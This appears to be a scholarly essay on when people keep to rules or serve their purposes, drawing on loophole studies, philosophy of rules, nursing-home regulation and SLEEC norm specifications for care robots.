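In *Crime but Not Punishment?* (2019), Bregant, Wellbery and Shaw distinguished breaking a rule from deserving punishment. They found that children were more lenient towards someone who broke a rule without violating its spirit. For example, if running indoors is forbidden so that nobody gets hurt, a girl who runs in an empty building might deserve less punishment. A further experiment found that the children's leniency did not depend on assuming that less harm had resulted.

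This suggests that children can consider a rule's purpose before anyone has taught them a long list of exceptions. It doesn't show that they think the rule stops applying. A child might believe that the girl broke the rule but shouldn't be punished, much as Mencius thought a man broke the ritual by rescuing his sister-in-law.

In the opposite case, a loophole, someone follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Suppose a father who wants his daughter to do her homework tells her that she can't watch television on the sofa, so she watches it from the floor. To do this deliberately, she has to know what he wants and notice that his words allow something else. If she hadn't understood what he wanted, she would have made an honest mistake.

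Bridgers and colleagues found in *Loopholes: A Window into Value Alignment and the Communication of Meaning* that people often exploit loopholes, usually with someone of equal or higher standing, and that people reliably distinguish a loophole from both obedience and disobedience. Participants expected others to look for loopholes when their goals conflicted with the other person's and refusing openly would have bad consequences. The daughter on the floor fits both conditions, since she wants to watch television and would get into trouble if she just said no.

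The same group's *Learning Loopholes* (2025) reports four studies with 723 participants in the United States. It found that children start to use loopholes at about five or six, and that they expect to get into less trouble for a loophole than for refusing outright. They apparently understand that following the literal words gives them some protection, even when everyone knows what the speaker meant.

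People who knew a rule only as a list of approved and forbidden acts would struggle to recognise a new loophole, because it would look like any other act not on the list. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can distinguish a rule's purpose from its wording. But they are less direct evidence about social norms, because the daughter only has to work out what her father wants. No particular person issued the norm of queuing, so a man who holds places for twenty neighbours can't find its purpose by working out what a speaker meant.

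### Remembered exceptions and new cases

People must work out an answer when they judge an unfamiliar map or an offer to paint a neighbour's house, because they have no learned exception to look up. So it is implausible that people rely only on stored exceptions, even if a long enough list could reproduce many of their answers.

People are unlikely to work everything out from purposes. A customer who sees someone ask for a clean spoon doesn't need to imagine a negotiation among everyone in the deli. *Flexibility in moral cognition*, by Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, proposes that people use a simple rule in most cases and consider its function in novel ones. White and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility: people learn from repeated experience that someone who has waited should get what he waited for, then apply this principle without thinking about where it came from. The principle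 is a stored rule, but it also expresses part of the queue's purpose.

The evidence therefore suggests that people use both the rule and its purpose, and that how much they rely on each varies from person to person and with what is at stake. The queue studies support this mainly for Americans. White and colleagues recruited only American adults, and all but one of the people who made moral judgments about the water game had grown up in the United States. People who learned different queuing customs might make different exceptions, even if they reasoned in the same way.

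It is also unclear how much of people's reasoning about new cases involves consulting a rule's purpose. On Leibo and colleagues' theory, a participant could judge the case of the crushed cookies by its resemblance to that of a dropped spoon rather than by the rule's purpose, and most of the queue cases don't rule this out.

A better test would use a familiar exception in a case where allowing it defeats the purpose of the rule. Suppose the school has only ten napkins left for twenty children, and a girl who already has her snack wants to go to the front of the line for one. A participant who just remembers that napkins are an exception would let her go, while one who thinks about the purpose of the line would probably tell her to wait, since the children now have to share the napkins.

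## When is it better to keep to the rule than to serve its purpose?

People can often see that a rule has stopped serving its purpose, but that doesn't settle whether they should break it. Suppose a pharmacy serves people in order of arrival, with an exception only for medical emergencies, and a man asks to go first because his bus leaves in four minutes. The pharmacy assistant is sure that letting him through would be fairest. Someone who believes in firm rules can agree with her and still think she should make him wait.

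### Reasons for a practice and reasons within it

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an action within it. By a practice he means an activity that a system of rules sets up, such as a game, a trial or a parliament. If a boy asks his father why J went to jail, the father says that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father might say that it protects good people from bad ones. Legislators should consider this protection when they decide what laws to have, but it doesn't follow that a judge may consider it when she decides whether J is guilty.

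Rawls was defending utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Critics said that a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if this deterred enough criminals. Rawls replied that some official would need the authority to do it, so we should ask whether an institution that gave officials this authority would do any good. He called this imaginary institution "telishment". During a crime wave, its officials may frame an innocent man whenever they think this is best for society. It is hard to see who could check on them, since the scheme depends on deceiving the public. People who heard about a conviction wouldn't know whether to feel sorry for the convict or whether they might be next.

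He treats promises similarly. People make promises so that others can plan, and this works only because the person who promises gives up the right to do whatever later seems best. If Ana told her neighbour that she hadn't collected his prescription because not going was best on the whole, Rawls would wonder whether she knew what a promise was. But a practice can allow more specific defences, and he thinks utilitarians would want every practice to make an exception when following it would have extremely severe consequences. Ana may therefore take her son to hospital, but she may not reconsider her promise every time something slightly better comes up.

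Rawls thinks philosophers have missed this because they treat rules as summaries of past decisions. On this view, a rule is a guide to what has usually turned out best, and anyone may set it aside in an unusual case. The rules of a practice are different because they define what people are doing. A batter who asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion would seem to be joking. He may campaign to change the rules of baseball, but he does that as a reformer, not as a batter.

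A queue is partly a practice of this kind, since nobody can push into a queue that doesn't exist. But a pharmacist can hand over medicine with or without a queue, and Rawls himself thought that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life. His argument leaves open which defences a practice should allow. In a queue, it rules out "it would be better on the whole if I went next", but not a narrower defence such as "my bus leaves in four minutes".

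The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected in 1956 that it is "rule worship" to keep to a rule while knowing that breaking it would do more good. The usual reply is that people seldom know this as well as they think they do.

### Assistants who make mistakes

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer calls rules entrenched generalisations. The minimum driving age rests on a generalisation about young drivers, which becomes entrenched when officials apply it even to a careful fifteen-year-old. He argues that without entrenchment, a rule itself makes no difference to what people decide. For example, a shop assistant who serves people in order of arrival only when she thinks that is fair is just doing what she thinks is fair.

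Schauer accepts that an entrenched rule will sometimes give worse results than an ideal judge would, but he thinks it can still be worth keeping because rules allocate power. The owner of the pharmacy may not want his assistants to decide who deserves to go first, since some of them would decide badly. Entrenchment comes in degrees, so people can keep to a rule despite most reasons for breaking it and still break it for a very strong one.

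Suppose 100 customers ask to go ahead of the others, and only ten have strong enough claims that it would be fair to let them. A rule that allows no exceptions gives the wrong result for those ten. An assistant who judges each request herself will do better than the rule only if she misjudges fewer than ten of the 100.

| Policy | Strong claims refused | Weak claims allowed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
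| No exceptions | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Assistant who misjudges 20% | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Assistant who misjudges 5% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The assistant who misjudges 20% of requests lets 26 people through, but only eight of them should have gone. All 26 look to her like cases where the rule defeats its purpose. When she thinks she has found an exception, she is wrong more than two times in three, because weak claims are much more common than strong ones.

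These totals treat all mistakes as equally bad. If refusing a strong claim is five times as bad as allowing a weak one, the rule's total is 10 × 5 = 50 and the less reliable assistant's is 2 × 5 + 18 = 28, so her judgment is better than the rule. In general, if refusing a strong claim is k times as bad, the rule is better only when the assistant's error rate is above k/(k + 9). For k = 5 this is about 36%, and for k = 100 it is about 92%. An owner could therefore sensibly forbid exceptions for buses and allow them for heart attacks, even if his staff are no better at judging one than the other.

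The totals also assume that customers ask equally often under both policies. If customers learn that the staff are flexible and weak requests double, the more reliable assistant makes 9.5 mistakes a month, hardly fewer than the rule produces.

### Ignoring a good reason

Joseph Raz explained how it can be rational to set aside a reason without denying that it is a good one. In his example from *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), a friend offers Ann an investment after a long day, and she must decide by midnight. She refuses because she is too tired to trust her judgment. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her opinion of the investment, though it has no bearing on whether the investment is good. Raz calls this an exclusionary reason.

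On Raz's account, a rule gives people a reason to do something and also excludes some of their reasons for doing otherwise. The pharmacy's rule gives the assistant a reason to serve whoever arrived first, and a reason not to act on her own view of who deserves to go first. If order of arrival were merely a strong reason, she would still have to weigh it against every customer's story.

A rule can exclude some reasons and not others, so it can require the assistant to ignore buses but not heart attacks. But if she has to weigh everything to find out whether a case is serious enough, the rule hasn't saved her any deliberation. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz points out that a clear mistake need not be a large one. Suppose someone adds up a long column of numbers, exactly one of which has a fraction, and gets a whole number. The answer is clearly wrong, though the error may be tiny,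 while finding a large error might mean doing the whole sum again. Raz says only that people could disregard a clearly mistaken rule without reopening every question it was meant to close, not that they may always do so. A man lying on the pharmacy floor is a clear case in this sense, unlike a man looking anxiously at his watch.

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue in *The Rule of Rules* (2001) that a rule-maker can have good reason to demand obedience when a follower has good reason to disobey. Suppose the owner has ten assistants. When they use their own judgment, one misjudges 2% of requests and the other nine misjudge 20%, for an average of 18.2%. A rule without exceptions gets only 10% wrong, so the owner has good reason to demand that all ten follow it. But the best assistant has good reason to ignore it, because she would make fewer mistakes on her own.

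The owner could exempt her if he knew who she was, but the other nine may each believe they are the exception. Alexander and Sherwin think no argument can reconcile the owner's reason for imposing the rule on everyone with an employee's reason for breaking it when it is wrong. The owner can punish everyone who breaks the rule, which means he will sometimes punish someone for doing the right thing, or he can falsely persuade his staff that the rule is always right.

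### Trusting other people to keep to a rule

Other people also need to know what someone will do. In "Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad" (2000), Brad Hooker objects that particularists would be hard to predict and therefore hard to trust. Suppose Ana promises to collect her neighbour's prescription, and he knows only that she decides every case on its merits and accepts no general principle about promises. He can't tell what she might count as a good enough reason to stay at home, so he would be wise to ask his sister to go instead.

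A particularist could answer that Ana will keep her promise whenever she ought to. That doesn't help the neighbour if he can't predict when she will think she ought to. People do predict what their friends will do without knowing their principles, because they know their characters, but they can't do this with strangers.

The objection is weaker as an argument for generalism. Ross held that promises always count but no rule settles how much, so the neighbour might find a follower of Ross nearly as hard to predict. The neighbour needs someone who treats her promises as decisive in nearly every case. Hooker's point therefore supports firm rules wherever strangers have to rely on each other, and it fits the finding that people turn to a rule's text when they need to give the same answer as someone else.

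### Excuses that sound like purposes

An assistant may misjudge a case honestly, but a customer who wants to go first has a motive to misjudge it. Sykes and Matza, in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), ask how young delinquents can break norms that they largely accept. They suggest that delinquents stretch excuses that other people, and the criminal law, already recognise. They describe five ways of doing this, and all of them are easy to imagine in a queue:

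- *Denial of responsibility.* The offender blames something he can't control. A man pushes in and says that the bus timetable gave him no choice.
- *Denial of injury.* He says he did no real harm, as when a boy who steals a car says that he borrowed it. In a queue, he says it will only take a minute.
- *Denial of the victim.* He says the other person deserved it. The woman in front was staring at her phone and let a space open up.
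- *Condemnation of the condemners.* He attacks his critics. The pharmacist lets her own friends through, so she is in no position to complain.
- *Appeal to higher loyalties.* He puts the needs of his friends or family above the rule. His mother is at home waiting for her tablets.

Most of these resemble exceptions that people rightly accept. A paramedic appeals to something more important than the queue, and the customer who needs a clean spoon really will take only a moment. If the rule includes the exception "unless this would defeat the point of queuing", a customer can try any of the five, and may believe what he says. He would find it much harder to claim a specific exception such as "unless someone has collapsed".

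Sykes and Matza proposed a theory of delinquency but did not test whether flexible rules produce more excuses. It is also hard to tell whether an offender's excuse made the act possible or came afterwards. Strict wording also allows abuses that need no excuse, such as that of the man with twenty neighbours' prescriptions, who is following the rule.

### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

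In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared how two countries inspected nursing homes and concluded that detailed rules were less predictable than vague ones, the opposite of what they had expected.

In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, including that staff should respect residents' dignity and that homes should provide a "homelike environment". In the United States, industry, consumer groups, lawyers and scientists had all pressed for narrower rules, and by 1986 there were more than 500 federal ones. Most inspectors also had to apply state rules, which brought the total to over a thousand.

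The Australian study sampled 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team of two or three people inspected each home for about six and a half hours. An experienced nurse inspected it at the same time, without discussing the standards with the team. Both then rated the home on each standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". On the standard for a homelike environment, the team and the nurse gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they had compared notes. For a home's total score on all 31 standards, the reliability coefficient was 0.93 before they conferred and 0.96 afterwards, where 1 means perfect consistency.

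The American figures, which Braithwaite and Braithwaite take from earlier studies, are much lower. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and agreed on 8% of the 437 deficiencies they cited between them. In Tennessee, two teams visited 21 homes a day apart, and the second team found twice as many deficiencies but cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first had cited. The best American result came from 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, where two teams inspected at the same time and 58% of the deficiencies appeared on both lists.

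But these percentages measure different things, because the Australian ones include standards that both sides rated as met, while the American ones count only deficiencies. Suppose two teams check 500 rules and each cites ten deficiencies, none of them the same. They agree on 96% of the rules but on none of the deficiencies. Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly address this problem by showing that fewer than half the homes met 12 of the 31 Australian standards, and that the raters agreed about failures as readily as about passes. The Australian ratings do seem to have been consistent, but comparing 88% with 8% exaggerates the difference.

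Their explanation comes mostly from watching 59 Australian inspections and 44 American ones. The American teams had far too many rules to check and forgot some completely. When they noticed a problem, they looked through the list for a rule to cite, and might find one, two or three depending on how hard they looked. They looked harder if they thought a home wasn't trying. Having more rules therefore gave inspectors more discretion. An Australian team could discuss its evidence on all 31 standards, and had to explain its ratings to the home's managers.

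Managers also found precise rules easier to satisfy on paper. If inspectors count how many residents attend an activity, a manager can wheel in sleeping residents. An inspector who asks residents whether they enjoy themselves is harder to prepare for.

One Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms sharing a toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them, so he ignored the violation. He warned the managers that one of his colleagues might still cite them. His decision served the purpose of the regulation, but it made enforcement less predictable, because the managers now had to guess which inspector would come next.

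Braithwaite and Braithwaite say that their conclusion may be wrong, since all the studies were small and had design flaws. Their own study compared inspectors within a state, and they suspect that ratings differed between states. Inspectors can also agree and be mistaken. American teams watched staff give out medicines and often found errors in 10% of cases or more, a problem that Australian visits regularly missed. Two Australian teams that asked about residents' money would probably agree, but a full audit might show that the home was defrauding the residents.

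The comparison also can't separate the effect of the Australian standards' breadth from the effect of their small number. There were only 31, and 93% of the directors of nursing had taken a course on them. In a pilot study in Wisconsin, pairs of professionals who rated homes on 11 criteria reached a reliability of 0.78, which suggests that a short list helps. A system with 31 precise rules would help separate the two effects, but Braithwaite and Braithwaite had none to study. Braithwaite and colleagues later included England in a comparison in *Regulating Aged Care* (2007).

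### What rules cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. A list of chemicals that nobody may release into a river is a rule, because lawmakers have decided in advance which chemicals are hazardous. "Do not release hazardous substances" is a standard, because a court decides which substances are hazardous after the release. Rules usually cost more to make, but standards cost more to use, since people must predict what a court will decide and the court must then work it out.

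A rule is therefore cheaper if people will use it often. Kaplow's later summary, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), gives the example of dry cleaners, most of which have the same fluids to dispose of. It makes sense for a regulator to study those fluids once and publish the answer, rather than have thousands of small shops each investigate. If hardly anyone uses a chemical, the regulator might write a careful rule for a situation that never arises.

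The same reasoning applies to the man with twenty prescriptions. Suppose a chain of pharmacies would need 200 hours to work out a good rule on collecting prescriptions for other people, and the rule would save five minutes of argument each time. The chain would recover the 200 hours after 2,400 cases, which would take 24 weeks if each of its 100 branches had one case a week. A single shop with one case a week would need 46 years, so it should probably leave the matter to its staff.

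Kaplow also denies that standards are always more subtle than rules. A court applying a standard could consider everything relevant, but it won't commission expert studies to settle a small dispute. Tax codes are rules, and they make far more distinctions than a jury would if it had to decide what a taxpayer ought to pay.

His claim that rules are easier to apply compares a rule with an equivalent standard, not a thousand rules with 31 standards, so the nursing homes don't necessarily contradict it. He expects people to ignore details that take too much effort to learn. He also counts a law as rule-like if people already know how officials will apply it, whatever its wording. After the courses and discussions in Australia, "homelike environment" may have been more rule-like than a precise regulation that half the inspectors had forgotten.

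Kaplow makes an exception for areas such as tax evasion, where a more specific rule can help people get around it. If the pharmacy limits each customer to five prescriptions, for example, the man with twenty can bring three friends to collect the rest.

### Firm rules and flexible ones

A firm rule works well when a man asks to skip the line so he won't miss his bus. Requests like his come up every day, most of them are weak, and he can usually catch another bus. The assistant has no time to check his story, and she may favor him because she likes him. The others in line also decided whether to stay based on its length. When one of these conditions changes, the answer can change too. If the next bus is tomorrow morning, refusing him is a much worse mistake. If only two people are waiting and she knows them both, she is less likely to misjudge their claims and can explain her decision to them.

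Someone who doesn't know what a rule is for has a further reason to follow it. The cook, for example, can't tell why her neighbours wash their cassava for days. The assistant knows what queues are for, so she has less reason to follow the rule when it plainly fails.

A rule may also outlive the conditions that made it sensible. Rawls remarks that every set of rules assumes background circumstances that nobody could state in full, and that when these change, a person may be released from the rule without breaking faith with the practice. After the flood, the staff at the emergency clinic shouldn't keep to order of arrival and make exceptions for one patient after another. They need a different rule, and if possible they should agree on it before the afternoon patients arrive. (None of this gives anyone a reason to keep to a rule whose purpose is bad. A conductor who enforced Louisiana's railway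 law predictably was not doing better than one who looked the other way.)

When waiting does little harm, it often helps to have one person apply a rule and another decide whether to change it. The assistant can refuse the man who has a bus to catch today and tell the owner that the rule seems too strict. The owner can then find out how many people ask, how often they miss their buses and whether the other customers would mind. She can't learn any of this from one man at the counter. This approach doesn't work for the man on the floor, who needs help now.

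The man with the bus can also ask the people ahead of him to let him go first, which doesn't require her to judge anything. The rule protects their places, and they are free to give them up.

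## What happens when robot designers write the exceptions into the rules?

A pharmacy assistant who follows a firm rule can still notice when the rule has gone badly wrong, but a robot can do so only if its designers foresaw the problem and gave it a way to detect it. People who build robots for homes and hospitals therefore have a practical reason to write exceptions down in advance. The most developed attempt uses SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that, unless ...", and the "unless" clauses list the exceptions, called defeaters.

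### From principles to a rule about curtains

Townsend and colleagues devised the method. Their main example is a robot, still under development, that helps someone get dressed at home. It can watch, listen and speak, open and close the curtains, and call a support team. They want users, carers, engineers, lawyers, philosophers and others to write its rules together in five stages:

1. The group chooses the principles that matter for this robot. It starts from Ross's list of duties and adds principles from laws, professional codes and local customs. For the dressing robot, these include autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
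2. It finds a proxy for each principle, which is something the robot can act on that stands in for the principle. It matches the proxies to the robot's abilities and writes preliminary rules.
3. It asks which other principles each preliminary rule might threaten.
4. If two principles conflict, it decides which matters more in this setting and writes a defeater.
5. It records how each clause affects each principle, then goes back to the third stage in case the new clause has caused a new problem.

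The robot can't detect autonomy, so it relies on a proxy it can detect, which is whether someone has said yes. But a woman who says yes because she is afraid of annoying her carers has assented without choosing very freely. Townsend and colleagues accept that a set of rules about privacy may not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. The robot's sensors also limit which exceptions are useful, since a clause about distress has no effect if the robot can't recognise distress.

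The curtain rule begins with respect for autonomy: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them. But the user may be undressed, so the group adds that in this case the robot should keep the curtains closed and explain why. Refusing might upset her badly, however, so the group adds a second exception. If she is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all. Each clause protects some values at the expense of others:

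| The user who asks is | The robot | Protects | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| dressed | opens the curtains | autonomy | nothing noted |
| undressed, not highly distressed | keeps them closed and explains | privacy, explainability | autonomy, psychological health |
| undressed, highly distressed | opens the curtains | autonomy, psychological health | privacy |

This record shows anyone who later wants to change the rule that the clause about distress exists to protect the user's psychological health. The wording alone does not show this, and the robot acts only on the wording.

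Townsend and colleagues mention another possible exception, for nighttime when the lights are off, because nobody could see in. They also give a separate rule that the robot should close the curtains while dressing the user, unless they are on the third floor or above. The first rule has no such exception for height, so the robot would refuse an undressed woman on the tenth floor who asks for some daylight, even though the other rule treats her height above the street as enough privacy. Height is also only a proxy for privacy, and a poor one if her window faces another tower.

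### Distress that has nothing to do with the curtains

Suppose a woman is half undressed when she hears that her sister has died. She is crying, and she asks the robot to open the curtains so she can see whether her son's car has arrived. The rule requires the robot to open them.

Opening the curtains may be the right decision, since the woman asked, but the reason for the exception hardly applies. Townsend and colleagues added it because refusing might cause distress, whereas this woman's distress has another cause and opening the curtains won't end it. She may also be too upset to remember that she is undressed. Her distress could then be a reason to protect her privacy more carefully, and a tactful carer would probably hand her a dressing gown first.

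The wording doesn't closely fit its justification, even in the intended case. A user who is already distressed when she asks is never refused, so a refusal can't have caused her distress. A user who is calm when she asks but is then upset by the refusal would presumably have to ask again.

The designers could change the clause to "unless refusing has made the user highly distressed". The robot would then have to know why she was distressed as well as how distressed she was. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes a way to measure how distressed a user is. Its robot combines the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature into a score between 0 and 1, and opens the curtains for an undressed user if the score is above 0.6. None of these measurements shows what is upsetting her, or even that anything is. In one of the paper's sample rules, an old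 person with high blood pressure, a high heart rate and a high temperature counts as highly distressed, though she might just have a fever.

Assadi and Inverardi treat "dressed" as a matter of degree too. In their example, a T-shirt counts for 0.4, trousers for 0.5 and a dress for 1, and the user is dressed if her clothes add up to at least 0.8. Letting the user choose these numbers is an advantage, because how much clothing she needs for privacy depends partly on her. But adding up garments is a strange way to measure privacy. In a second example, a sock counts for 0.12 and a hat for 0.11. If a tie counts for 0.1, as in the first example, a man wearing only trousers, one sock, a hat and a tie scores 0.83 and is dressed. They illustrate their method with a worked example and report no trial with users.

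### What "unless" means

Engineers have a formal language for SLEEC rules, which Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe. Leaving out some optional parts, a rule looks like this:

*when* event *then* response *within* time *unless* condition *then* other response

For example, when a mealtime arrives, a care robot must tell the user within ten minutes that it is time to eat, unless she is occupied, in which case it reminds her later. The mealtime is an event, and whether she is occupied is a condition the robot can check.

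People use "unless" without defining it, but a computer needs a definition. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, consider the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It is tempting to conclude that if she is in Rome, she doesn't attend. But someone could add, without contradicting himself, that she may join remotely from Rome. So they follow the philosopher W. V. Quine, who read "P unless Q" as "if not Q, then P". This leaves open what happens if Q is true, and the words "in which case" fill the gap. The curtain rule then becomes three ordinary conditionals:

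(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Here a means that the user asks, d means that she is dressed, and h means that she is highly distressed. The robot's possible obligations are to open the curtains (o), keep them closed (n), and say why (s).

The formula doesn't settle what the robot should do when a user isn't distressed and the robot can't tell whether they are dressed. Troquard and colleagues turn the rule into a computer program that treats anything it has no record of as false, so a robot that knows nothing about a user counts them as undressed and keeps the curtains closed. This default is cautious for clothing but would be dangerous for deciding whether someone wants an ambulance.

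Assadi and Inverardi object to Quine's reading of "unless" as "or". They argue that it makes a chain of such clauses ambiguous, because "P or Q or R" does not mean the same as "P or Q, and P or R". They prefer to write: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else, if she is not highly distressed, don't open them; else open them. For the curtain rule, both versions give the same answer for every combination of clothing and distress, because Troquard and colleagues specify a response for each case. But Assadi and Inverardi also print a general template that turns "when C, do A, unless ..." into "if C, do A, else ...". If a programmer replaced C with "the user asks", the robot would open the curtains whenever she asked, without checking the exceptions.

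How the clauses fit together matters more in a rule from De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. Their robot helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. If a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The rule then has three exceptions:

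- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage him;
- unless the robot has already encouraged him, in which case ask him what he wants to do;
- unless he has physical problems from the exercises, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

Suppose a man completes every repetition but hurts his knee. De Sanctis and colleagues follow Troquard and colleagues' logic, in which the robot reaches each exception only if the one before it applies. Because he finished his repetitions, the first exception doesn't apply, and the robot shows him the next exercise. Calinescu and colleagues instead give priority to the outermost exception, which would apparently bring the nurse. Two teams could therefore agree on the wording of this rule but build robots that treat the man differently.

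De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot would try encouragement before it interrupted a session. They add that severe physical problems should be handled by the robot's other software. That division is reasonable, but a nurse who read the rule would probably expect the last exception to cover the man's knee.

Troquard and colleagues also write a queuing rule for a post office where customers take numbers. A machine calls the next number unless someone further back has a disability and wants priority, and the customer whose turn it is has agreed in advance to give way to people with that disability. In their example, Ana has number 3, Bob has 4, and Luc, who is blind, has 5. Ana has agreed to give way to blind people, so the machine calls Luc and thanks Ana.

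This exception relies on the customers' consent, so nobody has to judge whose claim is stronger. But the rule doesn't specify when Ana's turn comes. Troquard and colleagues describe the exchange as a swap, which suggests that she takes Luc's place. If so, Bob loses nothing. If the machine called Ana straight after Luc, Bob would wait longer without having been asked.

### The fall alarm and the unconscious user

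Calinescu and colleagues' main example is a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Among other things, it watches for falls. Without its time limits, the rule for a fall is:

*when* HumanOnFloor *then* CallEmergencySupport *unless* (not humanAssents) *then not* CallEmergencySupport

The exception uses assent as a proxy for autonomy, forbidding the robot to call for help unless the person agrees. Someone who has slipped and feels fine may not want strangers at the door. But "not humanAssents" is true of a person who says nothing as well as one who refuses, so the rule also forbids the robot to call for help when a man is unconscious and needs it most.

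Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by changing the exception to "unless the user does not assent *and* is responsive". The robot must then also be able to tell whether the user is responsive, which it could do by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

The faulty rule is clear and consistent, and a robot could follow it perfectly, so nothing in its wording reveals the mistake. To find it, someone has to know that an unresponsive person can't assent and that the robot is supposed to be able to get help for such a person, neither of which is in the rule.

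*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of checking rules by computer that detects the error. As Calinescu and colleagues describe it, the method translates a set of rules into logic, along with statements of what the robot must never do and what it must remain able to do. The computer then searches for a possible course of events in which the robot obeys every rule and still calls for help for the unresponsive person. None exists, so the computer reports that the rules are too restrictive.

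So a purpose stated outside the rule revealed the error, but a person had to write that purpose down. Anyone who writes "the robot must be able to call for help for an unresponsive person on the floor" has already thought of the case that the rule omits. This makes the result less impressive than it looks, but the method is still useful because the person who states the purpose may not be the one who writes the exception, and with forty rules neither could easily work out by hand which ones together prevent the call.

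*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool of the same name that supports this method by checking for five kinds of problem: two kinds of conflict between rules; redundancy, where a rule adds nothing to the others; insufficiency, where the rules fail to prevent something bad; and excessive restriction, where they prevent something good. The tool's developers have tried it with eight stakeholders in a preliminary study.

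A computer can find conflicts and redundancy using only the rules, without knowing what any of them is for. For example, the care robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm goes off after a user has fallen and refused help, this rule requires a call, but the rule about refusals may still forbid it. To find out whether the rules are insufficient or too restrictive, the computer has to compare them with something else that people want.

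Finding a conflict doesn't show how to resolve it. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling for help to one minute, so that it ends in time for the robot to respond to the fire. This removes the contradiction, but it protects a clear-headed woman who refuses help from an unwanted call for only a minute. An exception for smoke alarms would have protected her choice for longer when there was no fire.

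The repaired rule still seems to miss a case. Suppose a user with mild dementia hits her head as she falls, then tells the robot she doesn't want anyone to come. She is responsive and does not assent, so the rule again forbids the call, at least for a minute. Whether that is right depends on how well she understands what has happened, which her answer to "Are you okay?" may not reveal. The computer would detect this problem only if somebody had stated that the robot must be able to get help for confused people as well as unconscious ones.

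Designers can easily lose an exception they already know about. Later in the same article, Calinescu and colleagues write that the robot would implement the repaired rule by blocking the emergency call unless the user assents or a more important rule applies, such as the one about smoke alarms. This summary leaves out whether the user is responsive, so a programmer who worked from it would repeat the original mistake.

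### Obeying every rule

Once designers have settled on their rules, they can check that the robot obeys them. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a design in which the robot finishes what it is doing before it responds to a fall. A verification tool finds a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the call for help comes too late. This check is valuable, but it doesn't test whether the rule serves its purpose, so a robot that left the unconscious man on the floor would have passed.

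De Sanctis and colleagues go further and make a robot obey its rules while it works. A separate program, the enforcer, monitors the conditions that the rules mention. When a rule applies, the enforcer sends the robot an instruction that takes priority over its other plans. Because the rules are separate from the rest of the software, designers can add or change one without rebuilding the robot.

They tested the enforcer on the nine rules for the rehabilitation centre. They generated 750 situations with random combinations of conditions, such as whether the patient was tired or the room was warm, and fed these to the system in place of a robot's sensor readings. The enforcer chose the response the rules required in all 750 situations. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average, a delay no patient would notice.

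Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Troquard and colleagues prove that working out what a set of SLEEC rules requires is "coNP-complete", which means that no known method is fast for every possible set. But real sets are small. De Sanctis and colleagues' rules have 23 clauses, and the largest set they use for comparison, from a case study called Autocar, has 39 rules with one or two clauses each. They also tested artificial sets with up to 1,200 clauses. The time needed to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but evaluating about 300 clauses still took less than a third of a second.

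The perfect score shows only that the enforcer follows the rules, not that the rules are good, because De Sanctis and colleagues worked out the correct response to each situation from the rules themselves. They also assume that the rules are complete, and so define the robot's behaviour as ethically acceptable when no rule calls for a correction. They acknowledge that an incomplete set could let the robot behave unethically.

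One of the nine rules, as printed, seems to have a mistake in its exceptions. The robot closes the door before a training session if the patient cares about privacy. If the room is too warm, it should ask her whether it may keep the door open. But the printed rule adds that if the robot has not asked for permission, it does nothing. The first time the room is too warm, the robot has not yet asked, so it does nothing and never asks. The last exception was presumably meant for a robot that has already asked, and the program may contain the correct version. If it doesn't, the 750 tests would not have revealed the mistake, because the printed rule requires the robot to do nothing, but anyone who knows why the robot should ask can see the mistake immediately.

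To evaluate the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts in turn, revising the rules as they went. The experts found them generally clear and correct, suggested an extra rule for patients who complain of tiredness, and corrected some of the links between rules and principles. All four were academics in computing or related fields who had published on SLEEC rules, so nurses and patients might have raised other cases.

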